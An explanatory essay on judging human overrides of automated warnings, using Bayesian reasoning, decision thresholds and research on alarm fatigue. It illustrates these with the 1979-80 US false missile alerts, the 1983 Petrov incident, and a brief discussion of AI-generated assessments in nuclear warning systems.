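# When operators should override automated warnings: what separates good overrides from bad ones

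## Warnings, overrides and how to judge them

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false computer warning of American nuclear missiles. In 2010 the controllers of an oil pipeline in Michigan dismissed alarms that pointed to a leak, but the pipe had burst.

Both decisions were overrides. A warning (also called an alarm or alert) is an automated signal that something dangerous is happening or about to happen. An override is a person's decision to dismiss a warning, disable a protection, undo an automatic action or disobey an automated instruction. Power stations, aircraft and hospitals have used automated warnings for decades. More recently, AI companies have added AI monitors, which watch other AI systems or people and flag or block what looks dangerous. Final responsibility usually stays with a human operator, who has to decide how to respond to a signal that may be wrong.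 *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, by the psychologists Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), treats this as decision-making under uncertainty, a problem for which statistics and medicine have standard tools.

The forms of override put people in different positions. A hotel porter who silences a fire alarm without looking for a fire dismisses a warning. A factory worker who tapes down the switch that stops a press when its guard is open disables a protection before any danger has appeared, so the decision applies to every danger that may arise until somebody removes the tape. A caretaker who closes the valve on sprinklers that have just come on undoes an automatic action, when doing nothing would keep the protection in place. A pilot who descends when a cockpit computer orders a climb disobeys an automated instruction, and may have only seconds to decide.

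### Why most warnings of a rare danger are false

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1940s and 1950s, sorts the results of any detector into four outcomes.

| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hit | False alarm |
| No warning | Miss | Correct rejection |

The table applies to the operator as well as the machine. Overriding a warning turns a hit into a miss or a false alarm into a correct rejection.

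Two numbers describe how well a detector works. The hit rate is the share of real dangers that set it off, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless occasions that set it off. If designers lower the level at which the alarm sounds, the detector misses fewer dangers but gives more false alarms. They need a better detector to reduce both kinds of error at once.

Neither number gives the operator what he or she most wants to know, which is how probable the danger is now that the alarm has sounded. That also depends on the base rate, meaning how often the danger occurs at all, before anyone considers a warning. Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest in odds, where the odds of a danger are the probability that it is real divided by the probability that it is not:

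odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. For a warning, it equals the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate.

Suppose an office building has a fire on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. It has a good fire alarm, which sounds on 99 per cent of the days with a fire and on only 1 per cent of the days without one. The odds of a fire on any given day are 1 to 9,999, and the alarm's likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. When the alarm sounds, the odds rise to 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101, so the probability of a fire is just under 1 per cent. Counting days gives the same answer, since 10,000 days will include one fire, which the alarm will almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms.

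The numbers are invented, but the result is close to what fire services see. London Fire Brigade (2024) reported about 52,000 false alarms from automatic systems in the year to March 2024, and said that less than 1 per cent of automatic alarms signal a real fire. Burglar alarms are little better. Seattle's police counted 13,000 alarm calls in 2023, and fewer than 4 per cent involved a confirmed crime that led to an arrest or a report, according to a letter that the local broadcaster KIRO 7 reproduced. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba had made the same argument about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*: because collisions are rare, most collision warnings will be false even if the sensors are sensitive and seldom err.

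### Why the base rate cannot justify an override

An operator should not ignore such an alarm just because it is probably false, since the same reasoning applies to every alarm from the system, including the true one. If 99 in 100 alarms are false, a porter who dismisses them all will be right 99 times and miss the one real fire. His record will look excellent until then, even though the building was no safer than one with no alarm.

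The base rate belongs in the calculation as the odds before the evidence, but it can't distinguish one alarm from another. To do that, the operator needs evidence that would differ depending on whether the danger is real.

Suppose the office sends a guard to the floor where the alarm went off. If there is a fire, the guard will see smoke or flames nine times in ten; if there is none, the guard will wrongly report them once in a thousand visits. A report of smoke has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, which raises the odds of a fire from 1 to 101 to about 9 to 1. A report that all is clear has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1, which lowers the probability of a fire to about 1 in 1,000. Either report would justify a decision that the alarm alone did not. The guard's visit is a plausibility check, a test of whether other observations fit a real danger or a fault in the warning system.

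Operators often attribute the warning to a harmless cause instead. Such an explanation can be good evidence that the alarm is false. If welding fumes set off the detector on half of all welding days, the alarm's likelihood ratio on those days drops from 99 to about 2. But welding also starts fires. If fires are fifty times as common on welding days, the odds before the alarm rise from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 199, and the probability of a fire after the alarm is about 1 per cent, the same as without welding. An operator who blames the welders without going to look has accounted for the false alarms they cause but not for the added risk of fire.

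Some public services require further evidence before they respond to an automated alarm. Since October 2024, Seattle police have sent officers to a burglar alarm only if the alarm company can supply audio, video, a panic alarm or an eyewitness as well as a tripped sensor, according to the Seattle Police Department's *Alarm System Monitoring*. In London, firefighters stopped attending automatic alarms in most commercial buildings during the day unless someone also calls to report a fire, according to the London Fire Brigade. Both services will miss some real emergencies that nobody saw or filmed. They accept this to save time, so their rules depend on how they weigh missed emergencies against time saved, as well as on the evidence.

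### Evidence that fails for the same reason

Further evidence helps only to the extent that it is independent of the warning, meaning that it would not be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the office has two detectors of equal quality and both go off. If their errors are unrelated, the likelihood ratios multiply, 99 × 99 = 9,801, and the probability of a fire rises from about 1 per cent to about one half. If both hang above the same kettle, steam that triggers one will trigger the other. The second alarm is then almost certain to follow the first whether or not there is a fire, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the probability stays near 1 per cent. An operator cannot tell from the alarms alone which case applies.

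Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several components that were meant to back each other up. The cause may be a shared power supply, a piece of software or a wrong assumption in the design. Two operators who read the same faulty screen can also fail together, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than one operator's reading.

Operators need to interpret a detector's silence as carefully as an alarm. If the second detector is in the same room and working, its silence is as strong evidence against a fire as the first alarm was for one. If it is in another wing, it would have stayed quiet either way, so its silence is not evidence about a fire in this room. To be reassured by a normal reading, an operator has to know that the instrument would have shown the danger.

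### How probable the danger must be before acting

Evidence gives a probability, and the operator still has to decide whether it is high enough. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, after all the evidence. Someone who acts on the warning wastes the cost of a false alarm if there is no danger, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Someone who does not act pays the cost of a miss if the danger is real, and the expected cost of that is p × C(miss). Acting is better when

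p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm),

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

Medicine has used this rule since the physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived it for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. The two forms are equivalent, but the medical one makes it clearer that B is the difference treatment makes to a sick patient. In the same way, the cost of a miss is only the harm that acting would have prevented. If no response could reduce the danger, however severe, this cost is zero and no costly response is justified under the formula.

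Suppose an unnecessary evacuation of the office costs £5,000 in lost work, and an evacuation during a real fire prevents injury and death valued at £2 million. The threshold for leaving is then a probability of fire of 5,000 / 2,005,000, or about 1 in 400. Given only the alarm, the probability of fire is 1 in 100, so people should leave even though the alarm is almost certainly false. Once a guard has looked and found nothing, the probability is 1 in 1,000 and they can stay at their desks.

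*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) uses a banking example to show that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In the example, refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance plus its 2 per cent fee, stopping a fraud is worth $20, and approving a fraud loses the whole sum. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment only if the probability of fraud is above about 40 per cent, but should refuse a $1,000 payment at about 4 per cent. London's fire rule follows the same logic. London Fire Brigade still answers every automatic alarm in homes, hotels, prisons and other places where people sleep, and BBC News' *London firefighters to halt automatic alarm callouts* also lists hospitals, schools and care homes as exceptions. The exception for hospitals makes sense even if their alarms are no more accurate than those on an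 industrial estate, because missing a fire at a hospital would be worse.

An operator needs less evidence to act when the response is reversible, meaning that people can undo it with little loss if the judgement behind it proves wrong. If a mistaken response to the office alarm cost £50 instead of £5,000, and still prevented the same harm in a real fire, the threshold for acting would fall from 1 in 400 to 1 in 40,000, and almost any alarm would justify a response. An irreversible response requires more evidence. If acting on a false alarm would do ten times as much harm as ignoring a real one, the danger has to be more than 91 per cent probable before acting makes sense.

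The formula so far assumes that the operator must choose at once. Often there is time to check, and checking has a price of its own: the effort, c, and the additional harm, d, that a real danger does during the delay. If the check always gives the right answer, its expected cost is c + p × d. Comparing this with the cost of acting and the cost of ignoring the warning gives a range within which checking is the best choice:

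c / (C(miss) − d) < p < (C(false alarm) − c) / (C(false alarm) + d).

Checking a warning before acting on it is worthwhile only when the probability of danger falls within a middle range. Below that range the danger is too improbable to be worth the trouble, and above it the operator should act without waiting. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out the general version, in which tests can err and can do harm. They called the lower limit the "testing" threshold and the upper limit the "test-treatment" threshold.

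In the office, suppose that sending somebody to look costs £10 and that the few minutes' delay would add £200,000 to the harm of a real fire. Looking first is then better than leaving first only if the probability of fire is below about 2.4 per cent, so at 1 per cent people should look first. If the fire would spread so fast that the delay added £1 million, the limit drops to 0.5 per cent, and at the same 1 per cent probability people should leave first and look afterwards. When waiting is dangerous and the response is reversible, operators should act and then check, rather than wait until they are certain.

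### How people misjudge warnings

Operators do not work through these sums, and research on alarms describes two ways their responses drift. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after many have proved false or trivial. Psychologists also describe a "cry-wolf effect", in which people who have met many false alarms respond slowly to later alarms or not at all.

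Manzey and colleagues studied both tendencies with a simulated chemical plant. In their first experiment, 56 students did mental arithmetic while an alarm system inspected containers of the product, showing a green or red light. The system caught 80 per cent of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the good ones. The researchers varied the share of bad containers so that between 10 and 90 per cent of alarms were true, and they told the students how reliable the alarms were. The students could not check whether an alarm was true. Those for whom only one alarm in ten was true acted on about 16 per cent of alarms by the second half of the session. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten.

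The scoring gave the students a reason to ignore alarms, beyond any tiredness or carelessness. They lost the same number of points for a miss as for a false alarm, so responding to an alarm made sense only if it was more likely to be true than false. A student who could not tell true alarms from false ones would therefore score best by ignoring a system that was usually wrong. Manzey and colleagues accept that such behaviour can be rational in those circumstances, though not from the standpoint of safety.

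In their second experiment, 80 students could check an alarm by opening an image of the container that always showed its true state, which took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even where nine alarms in ten were false, students checked most of them, and only two of the 32 students with the least reliable alarms ignored more than half. Students whose alarms were nearly always true often obeyed without looking. As a result, students made better decisions with the less reliable alarm. They responded correctly to 98 per cent of alarms when 10 per cent were true, but to only 87 per cent when 90 per cent were true. Obeying a system that is right nine times in ten is reasonable when errors do little harm, but it also leads to automation bias, because people check the false alarms no more carefully than the true ones.

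A third experiment lengthened the check to about 14 seconds and found much the same pattern, but a fourth found that giving participants extra work at the same time changed it. The participants were students in short sessions with a check that was never wrong, conditions quite different from a night shift in a control room. Still, the results suggest that a quick, trustworthy check reduces alarm fatigue more than telling people to pay attention does.

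### Judging the decision and not the result

People who look back on an override are prone to outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decider could know. In the classic demonstration, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students read short descriptions of medical decisions and rated the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the risk was the same in both versions.

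The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

The original study had only twenty students, but the finding has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version so that nobody could repeat an earlier answer from memory. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Unlike the original students, most of these participants thought that the outcome should count. The few who thought it should not still rated the decision lower after a failure.

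Outcomes can sometimes help in judging a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that an outside judge often does not know what the decider knew, so a disaster is some reason to suspect that there were signs to see. That inference weakens once an inquiry has established what the instruments showed and when. Hindsight bias is a separate error, in which people who know how things ended overestimate how likely that ending looked beforehand. The bypass experiment avoids this bias by stating the risk, but real accidents come with no such figure, so the judge has to reconstruct what the operator could have thought probable. Famous overrides also cannot show how often overriding a warning works, because they became famous for how they ended, and nobody writes a report on the thousands that made no difference.

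### Five questions to put to an override

Anyone who wants to judge an override fairly can ask five questions and answer them from what the operator knew or could have found out at the time.

1. Is there independent evidence? A second instrument or a second opinion counts only if it would not be wrong for the same reason as the warning.
2. What else should be visible if the warning is true? It is best to settle this before looking, since almost any reading can seem to fit a favoured explanation afterwards. The operator also needs to know whether the expected signs would have had time to appear.
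3. Is there a known or tested way for it to be false? A fault that engineers have reproduced is worth more than one that somebody has just thought of, and even a familiar fault has to be present on this occasion.
4. What does each error cost, and can the action be undone? This applies to the override as well as to the response. An operator can switch a silenced bell back on in a second, but may not be able to restore cooling to a machine that has already overheated.
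5. What would make the operator change course? A good answer names a reading or a time limit, such as shutting down if the pressure has not recovered in ten minutes. An operator who attributes each new alarm to the same harmless cause has no answer to this question.

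## False missile warnings in the United States, 1979 and 1980

Four times between November 1979 and June 1980, computer displays at American command posts showed Soviet nuclear missiles heading for the United States. The Soviet Union had launched nothing. Each time, the officers on duty dismissed the warning within minutes. They had good evidence for doing so because they could check the displays against the satellites and radars that were supposed to supply the data. They also took precautions in case they were wrong, and once they escalated an alert they already believed was false.

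### The warning network

US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alerts for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes how the network was meant to work.

Satellites watched for the infrared radiation of a burning missile motor and should have detected any launch almost at once. Ground radars then looked for the missile itself. The PAVE PAWS radars would detect a submarine-launched missile within minutes, and the older Ballistic Missile Early Warning System would detect an intercontinental missile several minutes after that. Another radar, PARCS, would detect intercontinental missiles near the end of their flight. An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched missile could take much less. The designers used two kinds of sensor, an approach they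 called "dual phenomenology", so that whatever caused a false reading in a heat detector would not also cause one in a radar.

All this information went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed it and sent the results to three other command posts: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, the Pentagon's reserve centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers. The satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars also reported directly to all four posts, so an officer at SAC could see both NORAD's analysis and some of the sensor data behind it.

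When the data were ambiguous, the four posts held a conference by telephone. There were three levels.

- A missile display conference brought together the duty officers. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine ones, mostly because a satellite had picked up some other source of heat or because somebody had moved or adjusted a sensor, and 78 more about detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980 the figures were 2,159 and 69.
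- A threat assessment conference added senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to help the forces survive an attack, including preparing airborne command posts for take-off. Hart and Goldwater counted four in those eighteen months.
- A missile attack conference would bring in the president. Nobody had ever convened one.

SAC also had its own procedure, which allowed its duty controller to order crews to their bombers on any sign of attack, without waiting for a conference.

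### Simulated missiles on live displays, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, the displays showed a mass attack of about 1,400 missiles, which came from a test scenario that had somehow entered NORAD's live warning system, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that the attack looked realistic and appeared at all four command posts. Comparing the posts' displays would therefore have made the warning more convincing.

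Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the episode to President Carter in a report that the White House aide William Odom forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Brown wrote that within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the sensor data did not fit a real attack. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were also working normally and had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on the way. Brown said the officers had conclusively judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's formal assessment that no attack was under way.

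By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Brown told Carter that no nuclear unit had gone to a higher state of alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says that bomber crews went to their planes. Brown wrote within two weeks of the incident and had access to the records, but he also had an interest in defending his department.

Engineers had been testing software on NORAD's computers, and the simulated attack passed to the live displays in a way they could not explain. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that the engineers could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for money for a separate test computer but had not received it, according to the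 National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012).

Test data reached the live system twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980. The second time, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Officers recognised both errors immediately and no forces moved. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), NORAD had told everyone concerned about the 6 March test 72 hours ahead and kept a telephone line open between them. The officers knew that a test was running and how it could produce a false warning, so they already had an explanation they could check.

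### 3 June 1980, minute by minute

The next false attack warning came in the early hours of 3 June 1980. The fault behind it had appeared briefly on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles and the reserve centre's showed 9,000, each for about six seconds. NORAD began to investigate but had not found the fault when it recurred.

The times below come mainly from Brown's memo to Carter (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980) and a NORAD talking paper (National Security Archive, *3/6 June False Indications*). Hart and Goldwater put the start at about 2.26 a.m. Washington time.

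| Minutes | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles, and 200 within seconds |
| 2 | SAC orders crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines |
| 3 | NORAD tells the other posts that all is clear |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display begins to show 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference; soon the display shows 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have already landed |
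| 15 | NORAD assesses the data as false |
| 24 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command begins an emergency launch of its airborne command post |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC's display had cleared soon after the crews ran to their aircraft. SAC told them to shut down the engines but stay on board, and they were still there when the warning of 2,020 missiles appeared.

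Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages constantly to show that the lines were working, and they had the same format as messages about a real attack. When there were no missiles to report, the spaces for the number of missiles contained zeros. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so 000 could become 002 or 200. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and showed nothing unusual, and its staff could not see the messages being sent to the other command posts.

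On 6 June NORAD was running its computers in the same arrangement as on 3 June to try to reproduce the error, and it recurred. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the reserve centre's showed 2,020. New software that should have caught the fault missed it. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. This time the officers ended their conference four minutes after the first false display and did not escalate, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

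The diagnosis never fully explained the false warnings, because a chip that inserts 2s does not account for displays of 9,000 missiles or of six. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence, according to the National Security Archive.

### Comparing the display with the sensors

Officers at the command posts told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that they had concluded within minutes that the June data were wrong. Their reasons were that the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different posts were seeing different data.

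Comparing the displays with the sensors was the most valuable check because the two could fail separately. A broken chip in NORAD's message equipment could put missiles on SAC's screen, but it could not affect what a satellite sent to SAC over its own line. A real attack would have registered on both. The officers could check this easily because the same boards showed the direct sensor readings and the computer's output. Brown wrote that the absence of any direct sensor readings of missiles had made the duty officers suspect a false alarm from the beginning.

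Telephoning NORAD was a good check in June 1980, when NORAD's screens were correct, but would have been a bad one in November 1979, when they showed the simulated attack. Looking for inconsistencies between the posts also worked only in 1980. The direct sensor readings showed that the warning was false both times.

A rough calculation shows how much each piece of evidence changed the odds that an attack was real. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that its computers or communications equipment sent a spurious message two or three times a year. This was an estimate, because NORAD had kept no records before June 1980. The calculation assumes that a real Soviet attack would come once in a hundred years and would certainly appear on the display. Attacks would then cause 0.01 warning messages a year and faults would cause 2.5, so the odds that any one message is real are 1 to 250. The table lists the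 other assumed figures, and Bayes' rule gives the last column.

| Evidence | Probability in a real attack (assumed) | Probability in a computer fault (assumed) | Odds of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack message on the display | 1 | – | 1 to 250 |
| Working sensors show nothing | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 | 1 to 250,000 |
| Numbers are incoherent | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 | 1 to 2.5 million |

In November 1979 the last line would have raised the odds of a real attack instead of lowering them. A coherent picture is more likely in a real attack than in a fault, and on the same assumptions it would have shortened the odds from 250,000 to 1 against an attack to about 130,000 to 1 against. The lack of any sensor detections was still the deciding evidence.

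When an officer sees an attack on the computer display but nothing from the sensors, the relevant comparison is between the rate of real attacks and the two or three spurious messages a year. The total number of missile display conferences is the wrong base rate. The posts held 1,622 of them in 1979, so if there were one attack a century, only about one conference in 160,000 would concern a real attack. But nearly all of those conferences began with something that a sensor had really picked up, or with a change to the sensors.

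The weakest assumption is that the sensors would stay silent in only 1 in 1,000 real attacks. An enemy might begin by blinding the satellites or feeding false data into the network. If one real attack in ten began that way and left the sensors silent, their silence would lower the odds of an attack only to about 1 to 2,500. The incoherent numbers would then be weaker evidence of a false alarm than the table suggests, since sabotage could cause both the silence and the confusion. Hart and Goldwater had a similar worry. They praised the officers for recognising the bad data, but asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of stray messages.

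A lack of radar detections is weak evidence against an attack in the first seconds after a launch, because the missile may not yet have come into view, but satellites should already have detected the launch. By the twelfth minute on 3 June, when the Pentagon's display began showing missiles, the first supposed submarine missiles on SAC's display would have been in flight long enough for radar to detect them. Operators did not need radar to doubt a screen showing that 220 missiles had already landed.

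### When a sensor is wrong, or the missile is real

In three other alerts from the same period, comparing the display with the sensors would not have been enough. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The display matched the radar data, but the radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) explained that the duty officer did not escalate because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Checking for confirmation from a second radar was a good test. Waiting for the predicted impact was conclusive but would have used up most of the time to respond.

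An earlier false warning, in June 1978, came from a fault in the PARCS radar's computer and led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference. Satellites and other radars should have detected any attack before PARCS did, so Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, considered an attack very unlikely from the beginning.

On 15 March 1980 a Soviet submarine force launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one of them might have been heading for an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. The missiles were real, so a warning of an attack would have been false even if every sensor had been right. The officers had to judge where the missile was going, which they could not do by comparing displays with sensors.

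### Which precautions were reversible

Starting a bomber's engines uses some fuel and wakes the crew, who can shut them down again. Losing the bombers on the ground would be far worse. If it were 10,000 times as bad as a needless alert, SAC should start the engines whenever the probability of attack is above about 1 in 10,000. Based on the display alone, the odds of attack are 1 to 250, well above that threshold, but they fall to 1 to 250,000, well below it, when the sensors are silent. The threshold for launching nuclear weapons is much higher. Even if a mistaken launch were no worse than failing to answer a real attack, an attack would have to be more than 50 per cent probable to justify a launch.

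On these figures, SAC could reasonably act first on 3 June and check afterwards. Brown (1980) made a similar defence to Carter in *False Missile Alerts*. The United States had kept armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, but now kept them on the ground. This was safer, but it meant SAC had to raise their readiness on any warning, however unlikely. The crews practised the procedure often, and Brown thought there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data.

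Hart and Goldwater agreed that sending out the crews was prudent and that the incidents had not brought the country close to nuclear war. In their view, the system as a whole had worked because people had corrected the machine. But the US General Accounting Office told Congress in 1985 that the false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

A precaution that one side can reverse may still alarm the other. Soviet officers who saw American aircraft taking off could not know that SAC or NORAD was about to call them back. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to Carter that the 1979 alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the worry was fair and asked whether Americans would not be concerned if a Soviet false alert had sent up a dozen planes (State Department, 1979).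 When journalists asked in 1980 whether alerts on the two sides could set each other off, a defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same fault could have been much more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. The calculation supports him. If a crisis made an attack a hundred times more likely, the odds after checking the sensors would be 1 to 2,500 instead of 1 to 250,000. Those odds would still be far too low to justify a launch but, given the assumed consequences, high enough to justify keeping the bombers' engines running. Soviet forces would also be more likely to react to the bombers.

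Repeated false alarms can also lead officers to ignore a real one. Brown told Carter that he was determined to prevent this.

### Why escalate a warning that nobody believed?

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reads the records less favourably than Hart and Goldwater. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer convened the first conference after NORAD had already said that all was clear. NORAD then assessed the data as false, and nine minutes later the duty officer raised the conference to the second level, a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too generous, because a threat assessment conference was a step towards war footing and there were simpler ways to tell people that nothing was happening.

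Under its standing procedures, Pacific Command responded to the conference by launching its airborne command post. The aircraft took off after officers had judged the warning false, and it stayed in the air for hours. The president's airborne command post had taxied into position earlier, but a senior watch officer told its crew to hold, according to the fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated.

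Podvig argues that the officers followed the checklist rather than their judgement. They had a procedure for responding to an attack message but none for deciding that they did not trust the machine. He makes a similar complaint about 6 June, when SAC sounded the alarm again although everyone knew that the system had been reporting false attacks, and then kept its crews on alert for 13 minutes after the conference had ended.

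The criticism is strongest for the second conference on 3 June. By then the officers had the sensor readings and NORAD's assessment, and no new evidence of an attack. The engine start on 6 June is easier to defend, because a real attack could still happen while the equipment was known to be faulty. But the fault made the display weaker evidence. If the equipment was producing a false attack every three days, or about 120 times a year, the odds of a real attack based on the display alone fall from 1:250 to 1:12,000. That is roughly the threshold assumed above for starting engines, and checking the sensor readings would have brought the odds far below it.

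Checklists are useful when operators have only minutes to act, and Hart and Goldwater thought them essential in a real attack, but they doubted that anyone could write one for every situation. The military's remedy was a better checklist. On 12 and 27 June, the Joint Chiefs ordered that commanders should not move forces on computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed them, according to Pacific Command's history for 1980, published by the National Security Archive. Under NORAD's version of the rule, SAC had to wait for NORAD to express at least medium confidence in the warning or, if NORAD was out of action, rely on the satellites and PAVE PAWS. NORAD also changed the format of its test messages and gave its staff a display of what they were sending.

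Under the new rule, officers could act on a warning only after making the check that had worked. This slightly raised the risk of losing the bombers in exchange for fewer false alerts, a tradeoff that made sense as long as the officers could read the sensors in seconds.

### The 3 a.m. telephone call

The best-known story about these alerts concerns Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, recounted it in his memoirs as Brzezinski had told it to him. At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him to say that 250 Soviet missiles were coming, then called again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. A minute before he was going to telephone the president, Odom called a third time to say that the other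 warning systems had detected no launches.

The story does not fit the records well. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates the call to 3 June 1980, which matches the hour and the rising numbers better. But NORAD reported all clear after about three minutes that night, and the command posts already believed the data were false by the time the senior officers joined the conference. According to a 1977 White House notification table published by the National Security Archive, a threat assessment conference reached only the White House communications duty officer. The national security adviser joined at the next level of conference, which nobody ever convened. Odom could have telephoned Brzezinski anyway. He did take a call at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, about the radar error off Oregon, and later described it to Brzezinski as "very chilling". Brzezinski may have combined several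 nights in his memory, so the story is poor evidence of how close anyone came to waking the president.

### If an AI system drew the display

Podvig wrote about the 1980 alerts in response to a current claim that keeping a human in the loop will make nuclear weapons safe from AI errors. In 1980, humans were involved at every stage. They had direct evidence that no attack was under way but still gave a great deal of weight to a screen of random numbers. He asks what they would have done if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system. Calling NORAD might not have helped, because NORAD might not have known how the system reached its conclusion either.

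Others have since reached similar conclusions. NTI (2025), an American nuclear security organisation, warns that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient if AI makes the information people rely on less reliable. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that a false positive could have devastating consequences because it is hard to explain how neural networks reach their decisions.

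The officers in 1980 dismissed the warning days before anyone found the faulty chip, because they could check the display against the sensor readings next to it. An AI assessment would preserve that check if the raw readings stayed on the board. If the assessment replaced the readings, or if the same software processed them before anyone saw them, an operator would have two displays that could be wrong for the same reason.

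An AI system might also advise restraint. An article in War on the Rocks imagines one that gives leaders compelling evidence that an alert is false. But a system that called every alert false would be as useless as the porter who dismisses every fire alarm, however often it was right.

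## Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, but he had much less evidence than the American officers of 1979 and 1980, who could compare their displays with other sensors within a minute.

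Most of the evidence comes from interviews that Petrov gave after General Yuri Votintsev, a retired Soviet commander, made the incident public in the 1990s. Petrov's accounts differ on several points that affect how good his reasons were for judging the alarm false.

### The satellites and the duty officer

Soviet ground radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of an attack. The Soviet Union added satellites, called Oko ("eye"), to extend this to perhaps 30 minutes, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The satellites looked for the infrared light of missile exhaust above American bases. They began limited operations in 1978 and went on combat duty in 1982, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002). Their control centre, Serpukhov-15, was about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow.

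Petrov was an engineer who had helped install the system and written its operating procedure. The centre had to validate any satellite warning before forwarding it to the main early-warning command centre.

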